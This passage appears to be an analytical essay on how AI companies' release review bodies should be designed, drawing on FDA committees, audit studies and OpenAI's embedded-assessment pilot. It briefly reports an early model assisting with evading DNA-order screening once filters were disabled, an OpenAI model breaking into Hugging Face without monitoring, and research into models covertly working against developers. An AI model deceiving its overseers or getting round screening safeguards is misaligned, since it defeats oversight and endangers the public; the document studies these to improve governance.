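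Suppose a release has a true net benefit of 1, and each veto holder's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single holder would wrongly judge the release harmful and block it 16% of the time. Four holders acting separately would block it about half the time.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest sharing evidence first. If people still disagree, each should consider what it would mean to be the only one who wants to act or to block, and should require a clearer case before doing so. In their example, where the true value is as likely to be negative as positive, each of four people should act only if they estimate the value to be above 1, instead of above zero. Four veto holders following this rule would block only if their estimate was below −1. They would block the good release 9% of the time instead of 50%, and would still block a release with a net harm of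 1 in 94% of cases.

The same reasoning leads a doubtful juror to vote with the majority under a unanimity rule, and it is sound only if the colleagues' approval carries information. If the other members are captured, a veto holder learns nothing from their yes votes and should act on his or her own estimate. Holding back a veto makes sense when the approval comes from other honest experts who have examined the same release, and much less sense when it comes from a product manager whose bonus depends on it.

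The political scientist George Tsebelis focuses on differences in preferences instead of errors. He defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Change becomes harder as veto players' preferences move further apart, but a new veto player whose preferences lie between those of the existing ones adds no further obstacle. A lawyer who would accept every release that the safety team accepts would block nothing extra if both always judged correctly. But people make mistakes, so even like-minded veto holders add refusals. A company that wants several departments to have blocking power can limit the added refusals by restricting each department's veto to its own subject. The security chief, for example, could block a release only over the theft or misuse of the model.

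### "This or nothing"

A veto holder can reject a plan but usually cannot choose which plan is proposed. Suppose the safety team thinks a model needs eight more weeks of safety work, but would accept as few as five rather than see the release cancelled. The product side wants one week and would accept up to 12 to avoid cancelling. If the product side knows the team's limit and makes a single offer, it will offer five weeks. The veto has added four weeks, but the team still gets three fewer than it wanted. If the team could set the conditions, it would get all eight.

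The product side can also make blocking a release less attractive. It might bundle the new model with a fix for a security flaw in the old one, so that a block leaves current users exposed. The safety team might then accept three weeks of work. Announcing a launch date to customers has a similar effect, because the team knows that everyone would blame it for a cancellation.

The safety team benefits when the product side is unsure how much work the team will insist on. If the product side thinks the team might refuse anything less than seven weeks, offering five risks losing the launch. If the launch is worth 12 weeks of work to the product side, it does better to offer seven when it sees more than a 29% chance that the team would refuse five. The team therefore has a reason to build a reputation for strictness, even by blocking a release it would narrowly prefer to allow. Such a refusal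 would be needless, even though nobody had misread the evidence.

The power to set conditions reduces the need for such tactics. A charter could let the safety team approve a release subject to specific safeguards, demand separate decisions on items the product side has combined, and see the deployment plan before anyone announces a date. The team could then respond to a weak plan by proposing a better one, and the company would know what it had to do to get approval.

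## Do outside members change decisions?

A safety team with a veto still consists of employees, whose salaries, shares and careers depend on the company. An outside member lacks those ties but may have others. Since a company can call almost anyone independent, it helps to break independence into five questions that an outsider can check against the charter:

- Who appoints the member?
- Who pays the member, and does the member earn anything else from the company?
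- Who can remove the member, and on what grounds?
- What may the member see?
- Whom may the member tell?

A professor whom the chief executive can dismiss at any time is not really independent. Giving the professor a secure five-year term fixes that, but a member who receives only a ten-page summary is still badly informed. Even a well-informed member depends on management to act if they may speak only to management. AstraZeneca's monitoring board, by contrast, could write to a government institute.

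Outsiders can fill three roles. A voting member votes on the decision. An observer attends the meetings and can usually speak but cannot vote. An assessor examines the model or the company's tests and reports to the body, whose members then vote.

Outside voters and outside assessors solve different problems. Suppose again that the company's tests miss the danger in one in ten unsafe models, so that a five-vote rule approves 8.9% of unsafe models. If the company replaces two honest employees with two equally skilled outsiders who read the same report, the approval rate stays at 8.9%. If an outside assessor runs separate tests and finds half of the missed dangers, the rate falls to 4.7%. Outside voters are more useful when employees lean toward release.

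### Financial ties and votes at the FDA

Genevieve Pham-Kanter's 2014 study in the *Milbank Quarterly* measured how closely members' financial ties were associated with their votes on the FDA's drug advisory committees. Some members have consulted for the company whose drug they are judging, own its shares, or have similar ties to its competitors. Pham-Kanter analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

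Members with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor that members with no ties had. That would raise a 50% chance of siding with the sponsor to 60%. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor but for none of its competitors, the odds were 4.97 times as high, which would raise 50% to 83%. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not differ significantly from members with no ties (odds ratio 1.16), perhaps because an expert who works for many companies has little to lose by disappointing one of them.

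The ties may not have caused the votes, since companies tend to invite experts who already like their drugs. The FDA had also screened members for conflicts before the meetings, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of larger stakes, such as a salary.

The ties also did not necessarily change what the committees recommended. In an earlier study in *JAMA* (2006), Peter Lurie and colleagues excluded members with conflicts of interest and recounted the votes. The margins usually became less favourable to the drug, but the majority outcome never changed.

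An internal review body is more exposed, because every employee on it has a tie to one company and no other. Suppose this tie multiplies each employee's odds of voting yes by 4.97, while outside members have no such lean. An employee who would otherwise approve 20% of unsafe models then approves 55% of them. With seven members and a five-vote rule, the results are:

| Outside members out of seven | Unsafe models approved | Safe models approved |
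|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 99.7% |
| Two | 14.1% | 98.4% |
| Four | 4.2% | 94.9% |
| Seven | 0.5% | 85.2% |

The first two outsiders more than halve unsafe approvals and add hardly any needless refusals. With the smaller factor of 1.49, outsiders matter much less. Seven employees approve 1.9% of unsafe models, and replacing two of them with outsiders lowers this to 1.3%. Nobody has measured the factor for employees of AI companies, and it probably differs between a safety tester and a product manager.

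### How much do outsiders say?

The table treats voting as the only way outsiders affect a decision. What they say in meetings may or may not affect it too. US ethics committees have included members from outside the institution for decades. Charles Lidz and colleagues recorded committee meetings at leading American medical centres and reported in 2012 that these community members took a smaller part in reviews than their colleagues did. In Klitzman's interviews, people on the committees disagreed about whom community members represented and how much science they needed to know.

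Community members often concentrate on consent forms, which patients have to understand. This work is useful, but an outsider on an AI review body who spends the meeting improving the public summary leaves the test results to the employees. None of this research establishes how often an unaffiliated member changed a decision. To find out, someone would have to give the same studies to committees with and without such a member.

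In a laboratory experiment, Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale (2009) asked groups of three students from the same fraternity or sorority to solve a murder mystery. After a few minutes a fourth person joined, either from the same house or from another one. Groups joined by an outsider named the right suspect 60% of the time, compared with 29% for groups joined by someone from the same house. The outsiders' presence seems to have made the original members work harder at reconciling their disagreements, though the outsiders themselves had not brought better ideas.

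The groups with an outsider were also less confident in their answers and thought the discussion had gone worse. A chief executive who asks the review body how well its new outside member is fitting in could therefore draw the wrong conclusion. But the students were solving a puzzle with a known answer and had nothing to gain from a wrong one, so the effect may be a different size in a review body.

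To encourage outside members to speak, a company can make one of them the lead reviewer for part of the evidence, so that the others expect a report from that person. It can also appoint at least two outside members. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, people went along with an obviously wrong majority much less often when one other person in the room disagreed with it.

### Google's council and Axon's board

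On 26 March 2019, Google announced an eight-member council of outside advisers on AI ethics, which was to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined the seat. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had ever met.

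Google's council had no decisions to influence, so it isn't evidence of whether outside members are useful. It does show how easily a company can end such a body when it alone appoints and removes the members. The council had no fixed terms or dismissal procedure, so Google could dissolve it within a day. The pressure came from staff who objected to a prospective member and was unrelated to a product launch.

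Axon's ethics board lasted four years and had at least one success. In 2019 it advised the company not to put face recognition on police body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough, and Axon agreed. Agreeing may have been easy, since Axon was not yet selling such a product, but the company did so publicly and would have found it awkward to reverse the decision.

In 2022 the board considered a limited trial of a taser drone, which police would use only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. According to members who later resigned, the board voted eight to four against the trial. That count implies 12 members, one more than Schuett and colleagues report. The vote was advisory, and members knew that Axon might proceed anyway. They were drafting a public report with the conditions they would want for a trial.

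Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Board members pleaded with Axon to hold back, but within days of the shooting the company announced the much broader school drone plan that led nine members to resign. Axon paused the project within a week of the announcement.

It is hard to say how much the resignations contributed to the pause, because the plan had drawn wide criticism. The resignations did get attention that the vote had not. But members can resign only once, and the board then loses its most critical members. An outside board that relies on resignation should save it for a case as serious as this one, which leaves it no good way to respond to a long series of smaller disagreements.

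### Directors who sit on both OpenAI boards

The directors of OpenAI's foundation probably have the most formal power of any outsiders over releases at an AI company, because the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a launch. Most of the directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. The agreements with the attorneys general required at least one director besides Zico Kolter to serve on the foundation's board but not the company's by late October 2026.

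OpenAI met this deadline. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the company, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September, about six weeks early. Two of the foundation's 11 directors now have no seat on the company's board.

The foundation's main power over the company is to appoint and remove its directors. If a simple majority of six decides, Kolter and Christiano would need at least four of the nine directors who sit on both boards to join them in voting against the company's board. If all nine recused themselves, two directors would be left to act for the foundation. The agreements require directors on both boards to attend yearly training on their duties to each, as Not For Private Gain notes, but the training does not remove the conflict of interest.

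Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI's website lists as customers. Bret Taylor, the chair, also runs Sierra, which has a partnership with OpenAI, and Adam D'Angelo holds shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. These ties don't show that anyone voted badly on a release, but they do mean the board does less well on the question of pay than on the question of access.

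The scorecard describes the appointment as the bare minimum. That is right in terms of numbers, but the choice of Christiano also matters, because he can judge technical evidence that most company directors would have to take on trust. The appointment matters most for releases if it comes with a seat on the safety committee.

### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, is further removed from decisions about individual releases. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Their special class of shares lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority.

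The trustees are therefore more independent than most of OpenAI's directors in how they are appointed and paid. They are vulnerable to removal, however, because under the 2023 terms a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 brought in public investors, many of whom presumably bought the stock for its returns. If the provision still applies, the Trust's security depends on how many votes those investors have and how large a majority a change requires. Founders with enough votes to block a change could protect the Trust from those investors, but the Trust would then depend on the founders.

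Even a secure Trust would work slowly. Trustees who thought a release had been reckless could elect different directors, who could then replace the chief executive. This would take months and come after the release. The prospect may make executives more careful, but the trustees cannot stop a launch that is a few days away.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

Until 2026, outsiders mostly contributed by testing models that a company sent them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that these testers often had limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Companies could also control what the public learned. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public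 information it could disclose.

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, after a similar pledge by Anthropic. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company's offices.

Six people from Apollo are spending four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults. Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) likens Goodfire's work to contract work.

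The most detailed public terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They can be read against the five questions:

| Question | Transluce's terms |
|---|---|
| Who appoints? | Transluce proposes staff, and OpenAI must approve them |
| Who pays? | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who can cut the work short? | OpenAI decides on requests for more access; the published terms do not mention early termination |
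| What may they see? | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their raw written reasoning; selected tests; transcripts; safety case documents |
| Whom may they tell? | The public, after OpenAI has asked for redactions; the Safety and Security Committee, without redactions |

The right in the last row is the most valuable. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can go to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee. The committee, which can halt a release, also gets the complete findings. However, nearly all the directors from whom its members are drawn also sit on the company's board.

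Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that such a model had been deceiving the staff who use it, the committee would know but the public would not. Transluce can, however, publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which makes it harder for OpenAI to present the assessment as a seal of approval.

Apollo has a similar right but faces tighter limits on talking to employees. Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz, it may not publish what it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation,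 according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

That rule undermines one of the best reasons for bringing in outsiders, because a tester who thinks a manager has hidden a result is unlikely to tell Apollo if Apollo must then tell OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

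Early in December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had narrowed the work to "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). The restriction might leave Apollo unable to say whether the models can act against users. To OpenAI's credit, Apollo could complain publicly during the pilot, but the complaint did not get it broader access.

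### What the assessors can block

No public account of the pilot describes any of the four organisations as having the power to stop a training run, an internal deployment or a release. OpenAI does not need their sign-off either. In its earlier *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo warned that such assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions.

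Timing limits their influence further. Transluce's pilot began in early December and runs for six weeks, and Apollo's lasts four months, but OpenAI can release a model at any time during either pilot. The company has also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but if assessors find that a model is unsafe to release, it could mean that their report comes out after the launch.

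A charter could give assessors more influence without giving them a veto. The review body could not vote until it had received the assessor's report or a deadline had passed, and the company could not shorten that deadline. The assessor would present the findings to the members in person, without a manager editing them first. If the body then approved the model against the assessor's advice, it would have to give written reasons that address each finding.

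### Who chooses the assessor?

An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who chooses and pays assessors matters a great deal. Factories there hired and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 plants and found that auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For about half of the plants, selected at random, the researchers assigned auditors randomly, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

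The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot separate the effect of payment from that of assignment or rechecking. Transluce refused payment, but OpenAI still chose its assessors, and nobody rechecks their work.

The prospect of future access can also influence a reviewer, much as a fee can. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while the terms of the second assessment are still open. This can matter even without a threat from OpenAI, because an organisation whose whole purpose is to examine advanced models has a lot to lose if companies stop giving it access. A company could reduce the pressure by fixing the terms of the second assessment before the first report is due.

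Jobs and takeovers create similar incentives. An assessor's employee may soften a finding in the hope of a job offer from the company being assessed. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods address this incentive, usually by barring people for a set time from moving between an assessor and the company it assesses. But a company can also buy the whole assessment firm. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. A company that wants credible assessors could promise not to acquire one for several years after an assessment.

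### What outsiders cost

Outside members increase the risk of leaks. The evidence for a release can include instructions that would help someone build a weapon, details of unpatched security flaws, and plans that a competitor would pay for. On-site rooms and company-owned devices, which OpenAI provides, reduce this risk while still letting members see the evidence they are supposed to judge. A company can also show the most dangerous details to only one or two outside members with the relevant expertise.

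Outsiders also tend to know less about the company's systems. Suppose an outside member judges models correctly 70% of the time, and an employee would do so 80% of the time if they had no lean toward release. If the employee's lean is slight (the factor of 1.49), the employee approves 27% of unsafe models and refuses 14% of safe ones, while the outsider approves 30% and refuses 30%. The employee is better on both counts. If the lean is strong (4.97), the employee approves 55% of unsafe models and refuses only 5% of safe ones. The outsider is then much safer, but refuses many more safe models. Access to employees narrows the gap in knowledge, because they can point out what an outsider has overlooked, so limits on access make outsiders look less competent than they could be.

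Outside members also have limited time. If a company reviews 15 models and major updates a year, and the evidence on each takes three days to read, an outside member needs 45 working days a year. Few people with another full-time job can spare that much, and a company that pays for only five days is getting the member's reputation but little review. It should either employ staff to support its outside members or ask them to attend only the most important reviews.

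Few people understand advanced AI without having worked with the companies that build it, and this shortage is the hardest to fix. Christiano once led research at OpenAI, was among the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust, and founded the organisation from which METR grew. A rule against all industry ties would exclude him and most other candidates. Pham-Kanter's results suggest a looser rule, under which a company could accept members with disclosed ties to several competing companies and refuse those who earn money only from that company.

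## How can a strict body keep safe releases moving?

Every extra vote, test and outside member adds delay, and while a safe model is held back, users go without it and the company loses sales. Delay also weakens the body, because managers who expect a three-month wait have a reason not to submit the model.

Very little evasion can cancel the benefit of a strict rule. In the seven-member example, an honest body approves 0.5% of unsafe models if it requires five votes and 3.3% if it requires four. If managers steer 2.9% of models around the five-vote body, as many unsafe models are released as under the four-vote rule without evasion. A smaller share is enough if they mostly divert doubtful models.

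From the 1970s to the 1990s, the FDA's critics complained more about slow approvals than about refusals, as Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues recount in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). In 1992 Congress used fees on drug companies to fund more staff for the agency, and attached deadlines to the money. An AI review body with a reputation for stalling could lose control of its timetable in the same way, and a chief executive can impose a deadline much more easily than Congress can.

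### The ethics committees' fast track

US ethics committees save time by sorting studies by risk. The chair, or an experienced member the chair picks, can review certain low-risk studies and minor changes to already approved studies without a meeting. This reviewer can approve a study or ask for changes, but only the full committee can refuse it.

Fast-track review can still be slow. Daniel Hall and colleagues timed 103 new applications at one US veterans' hospital between 2009 and 2011. Full-committee reviews took a median of 131 days from submission to approval, fast-track reviews took 85, and even studies that qualified for an exemption took 82. Researchers who were slow to make the changes the committee had asked for caused 80% of the extreme delays. One hospital may not be typical, but a shorter procedure saves little time if most of the waiting happens outside it.

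### Chains and parallel routes

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compare two ways of combining fallible reviewers. In a chain, a project goes ahead only if both reviewers approve it. With parallel routes, a project that one reviewer rejects can still go ahead if the other approves it. The table applies their formulas to reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, independently of each other.

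| Arrangement | Unsafe models approved | Safe models approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 80% |
| Chain of two | 4% | 64% |
| Two parallel routes | 36% | 96% |
| Two parallel chains of two | 7.8% | 87.0% |

The choice between a chain and parallel routes comes down to what the company should do when the two reviewers disagree. If one yes and one no is good enough for a release, nobody needs to consult the second reviewer after a yes from the first. If a split should mean no, both must approve. The chain is better when:

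a × x₁ × p₁(1 − p₁) < (1 − a) × x₂ × p₂(1 − p₂)

Here a is the share of projects that are good, x₁ is the gain from a good project, x₂ is the loss from a bad one, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances that a reviewer approves a good and a bad project. For reviewers who are right 80% of the time, p₁(1 − p₁) and p₂(1 − p₂) both equal 0.16, so they cancel. The chain is then better whenever x₂/x₁ exceeds the prior odds that a project is safe. If approving an unsafe project is 100 times as bad as refusing a safe one, a chain is better for a new model with odds of nine to one, while parallel routes are better for a small update with odds of 999 to one.

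Two parallel chains of reviewers approve fewer unsafe releases and block fewer safe ones than a single reviewer does. Sah and Stiglitz show that enough layers of this kind would eliminate almost all errors, and that only the cost of so many reviews prevents this. Their result assumes that reviewers err independently, so extra layers would help less when all the reviewers read the same report.

### Copy the fast track or reverse it?

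Under the ethics committees' rule, either the single reviewer or the full committee can approve a study. A reversed rule would let one reviewer refuse a model, but approval would need both that reviewer and the full body. Here are the results for a full body that requires five votes of seven.

| Who has to approve | Unsafe models approved | Safe models approved |
|---|---|---|
| The full body | 0.5% | 85.2% |
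| One reviewer or, failing that, the full body | 20.4% | 97.0% |
| Two reviewers or, failing that, the full body | 4.4% | 94.7% |
| One reviewer and the full body | 0.1% | 68.2% |

For small updates, an AI company should copy the rule but use two reviewers. At a cost ratio of 100, two reviewers produce lower losses than one when more than about one update in 670 is unsafe, and lower losses than sending every update to the five-vote body when fewer than about one in 43 is unsafe. Nobody can promise that a fast track contains almost no unsafe updates, so a second reviewer adds useful protection for little extra work.

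The full body should always have to approve new models. The fully reversed rule amounts to a one-person veto. A milder version would let any single reviewer delay a release until the next meeting.

A manager under pressure needs to win over only two fast-track reviewers, so it matters who picks them. The company could rotate the job among all members of the body and require at least one of the two to come from outside the product side.

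### Who decides that an update is small?

The product team should not decide how much review a release gets, and the decision should not depend on the version number. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on the same day in November 2026 but rated only Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Both models carried a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, although the ".2" might suggest a minor update.

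An update can also lose a safeguard that its predecessor had. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help someone evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The testers switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request in this test, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. Versions with all safeguards on had refused every request, so this fault alone would not have exposed the public, but it would have left the filters as the only barrier, and users can sometimes trick filters.

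Sorting by expected danger fails when the expectation is wrong. Constantin reports that the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was running without the company's new monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. In the seven-member example, suppose the sorting mistakenly sends one unsafe model in ten to the fast track. The overall share of unsafe models approved then rises from 0.5% to 2.5% with one fast-track reviewer, or to 0.9% with two.

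A charter can make the loophole smaller by reserving full exemption for changes that leave the model and its safeguards alone, such as a new price or a redesigned menu. At least the two reviewers should see an update if the company has:

- retrained the model or altered its weights
- removed, replaced or loosened a safeguard
- connected the model to new tools or systems
- opened it to a new group of users.

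Staff would run the safeguard tests on every update, switching off each layer of protection in turn, as SecureBio did with the biology filters. An update should go to the full body if any test result crosses a threshold or any safeguard performs worse than before.

Each update should be compared with the last version that the full body approved, not with the previous update. If the charter let through any update that raised a test score by less than 5% over the previous one, 14 updates of 4% each would raise the score by 73% without a full review.

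Anyone who wants an exemption should have to request it from the body itself, which should grant exemptions in writing. A written record would quickly have settled the dispute over the claimed exemption for GPT-4 Turbo. The body could also fully review one in ten exempted changes, chosen at random, so that managers would know a false description might be discovered.

### Conditional approval

A body that can approve with conditions has less reason to refuse a model that is nearly safe enough. But the company may launch the model and then never meet the conditions.

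American drug regulators have plenty of experience with keeping releases moving under strict review. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets companies sell a drug for a serious illness on indirect evidence, such as slower tumour growth, while they run a further trial to confirm that it helps patients. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* examined 32 such approvals from 2009 to 2018. The median number of patients was 164 in the original trials and 520 in the confirmatory trials. The FDA had converted 19 of the approvals (59%) to regular ones.

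Some of the failures stayed on the market for years. The FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 and revoked that approval in 2011, after the confirmatory trial found that it did not lengthen patients' lives. The FDA gave Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, accelerated approval in 2011 and withdrew it only in 2023, according to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*. Drugs approved through the FDA's faster pathways also lead to safety warnings and similar actions more often than other drugs do, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*. This doesn't necessarily mean the decisions were bad, because doctors accept more risk from a drug for a deadly cancer.

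An AI company should therefore attach an expiry date to each conditional approval. If the missing evidence has not arrived by then, access to the model would end or shrink unless the body voted again. The expiry date will be hard to enforce once thousands of businesses have built products on the model, so the body should require the company to meet the most important conditions before launch. The repair that followed SecureBio's preliminary findings took about a week.

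### Staged release

In a staged release, the company gives a model to a small group first and widens access only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the first stage reaches 5% of the eventual users and reveals 70% of unsafe models. If harm is proportional to the number of users, the average loss from an unsafe model is 5% of the full loss, plus 30% of the remaining 95%, or 33.5% in all. This reduces a cost ratio of 100 to about 34. At prior odds of nine to one, the threshold formula then gives a threshold of four votes instead of five, so more safe models pass at the first vote.

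A staged release limits harm only if somebody is watching and can stop the rollout. Each stage should require a new approval, since a rollout that widens automatically puts the burden on whoever wants to stop it. Staging does little about very rare harms, which may not occur among the first users, or about criminals who wait for general access. It does not help with a model that people can download.

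OpenAI introduces its models in stages, starting before any customer has access. It keeps them in isolated environments during research, tests their behaviour and monitors them closely when staff use them, and adds protection against misuse for the public release. A body that reviews each stage has evidence from the previous one, and its last review can be shorter because most of the questions have already come up.

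### Thresholds agreed in advance

In standard risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, organizations set their criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage. OpenAI had already defined a "Critical" model when it assessed Astra. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Once the company judged that Astra could do this, it didn't need a vote on whether the model required stronger safeguards.

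Preset thresholds mainly protect against reviewers bending the standard to approve an unsafe model. They can also prevent needless refusals, because a cautious member cannot demand a new test each time the model passes the last one. But a threshold can go out of date. According to Constantin, OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that its framework, most of which dated from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The timing was awkward because Astra was then approaching the top threshold. A charter could avoid suspicion that a threshold was loosened to suit a particular model by applying the change only to models whose testing has not started.

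### A second opinion after a refusal

An appeal is another parallel route to approval. Suppose the company can take a refused model to a second seven-member panel with the same five-vote rule, and the two panels err independently. The share of safe models refused then falls from 14.8% to 2.2%, while the share of unsafe models approved rises from 0.5% to 0.9%. If nine in ten models are safe and approving an unsafe model does 100 times as much harm as refusing a safe one, the appeal cuts total losses by more than a third.

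That result disappears if both panels read the same flawed report. When the tests miss the danger in one unsafe model in ten, the appeal raises unsafe approvals from 8.9% to 10.6%, and total losses rise slightly instead of falling. An appeal is therefore worth having when the second panel can order its own tests. Executives must not choose the second panel, or the appeal becomes an ordinary override. The company should get only one appeal per model, because each further appeal gives an unsafe model another chance of approval.

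### What deadlines did at the FDA

The FDA promised to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline, which became ten months for most drugs and six months for urgent ones. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Part of the drop came from the extra staff that the fees paid for.

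In a 2008 study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of getting a new boxed warning, compared with drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

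Three FDA officials, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, disputed the data and argued that the link did not hold up once the errors were corrected. Carpenter's team re-analysed corrected data and maintained that the link held. In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues repeated the analysis with a longer sample and again found that approvals just before a deadline were associated with more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from advisory committees suggested that the rush cut short the last stage of review, when officials settle the warnings on the label. But a 2017 study by Schick and colleagues again cast doubt on the original result.

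In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found a similar pattern around dates that have no legal force. In their data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of approvals came in December, more than twice the average for other months. American approvals also jumped before Thanksgiving, and Asian ones before the Lunar New Year, but not the other way round. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported side effects, including deaths, even after the researchers accounted for disease, market size and other characteristics.

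The bunching is well established, and the harm is likely but still debatable. None of these studies can measure how many patients benefited from faster approvals. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a rushed approval could be an improvement if regulators are normally too cautious.

Their explanation for why the rush produces approvals instead of refusals is that everyone can count approvals, whereas side effects may take years to appear. Carpenter and colleagues make the same point about deadlines, since a missed deadline is obvious at once and a bad decision may never be. This should worry an AI company, because a model launch is even more visible and the company's own managers set the date. In 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

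Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies that would suit a review body. The body can spread its decisions over the year, and it can put models approved during a rush into a "holding tank" for a second look before the approval becomes final. It could use the holding tank for any approval made in the last few days before an announced launch.

### What should silence mean?

A time limit needs a rule for what happens when it expires. Suppose an overloaded five-vote body fails to review one model in five by the deadline. If those models are approved by default, 20.4% of unsafe models are released, nearly all of them without review. If they are rejected by default, only 0.4% of unsafe models are released, but the share of safe models released on time drops from 85% to 68%.

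Counting silence as approval also rewards bad behaviour. A manager can submit four models in the week before a holiday, or use up the review period by answering questions late. If silence counts as refusal, a member who dislikes a model but would have trouble defending a refusal may be tempted to block it by not voting.

The FDA lets drug trials go ahead by default, but not drug sales. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the agency objects, although an ethics committee must still approve the trial. To sell the drug, the company needs the agency's explicit approval, even if the agency misses its deadline. The difference makes sense because a trial exposes a limited number of people under close observation and can be stopped at once.

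An AI company could apply the same logic by treating silence as approval for widening a monitored pilot by a small, fixed amount, and as refusal for every general release, new model and download. When a deadline passes, the case should go automatically to the board committee above the body, with a written explanation of the delay. This puts pressure on slow members without releasing anything. The deadline should count only the days on which the body has a complete file, because much of the delay at the veterans' hospital came from applicants.

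### Four releases in eleven weeks

OpenAI's releases in autumn 2026 show how tight the timing can be. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, is dated 3 September. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an update to two other models on 7 October. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November. The gaps were 34, 19 and 22 days. At that pace, a body as slow as the veterans' hospital's ethics committee would still be reviewing the first model when the sixth came out.

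A charter with the devices above might handle the four as follows.

| Date | Release | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Full body; strict conditions before launch; access in stages |
| 7 October | GPT-6 Sol and Luna update | Two reviewers within a week, or the full body if a safeguard has weakened |
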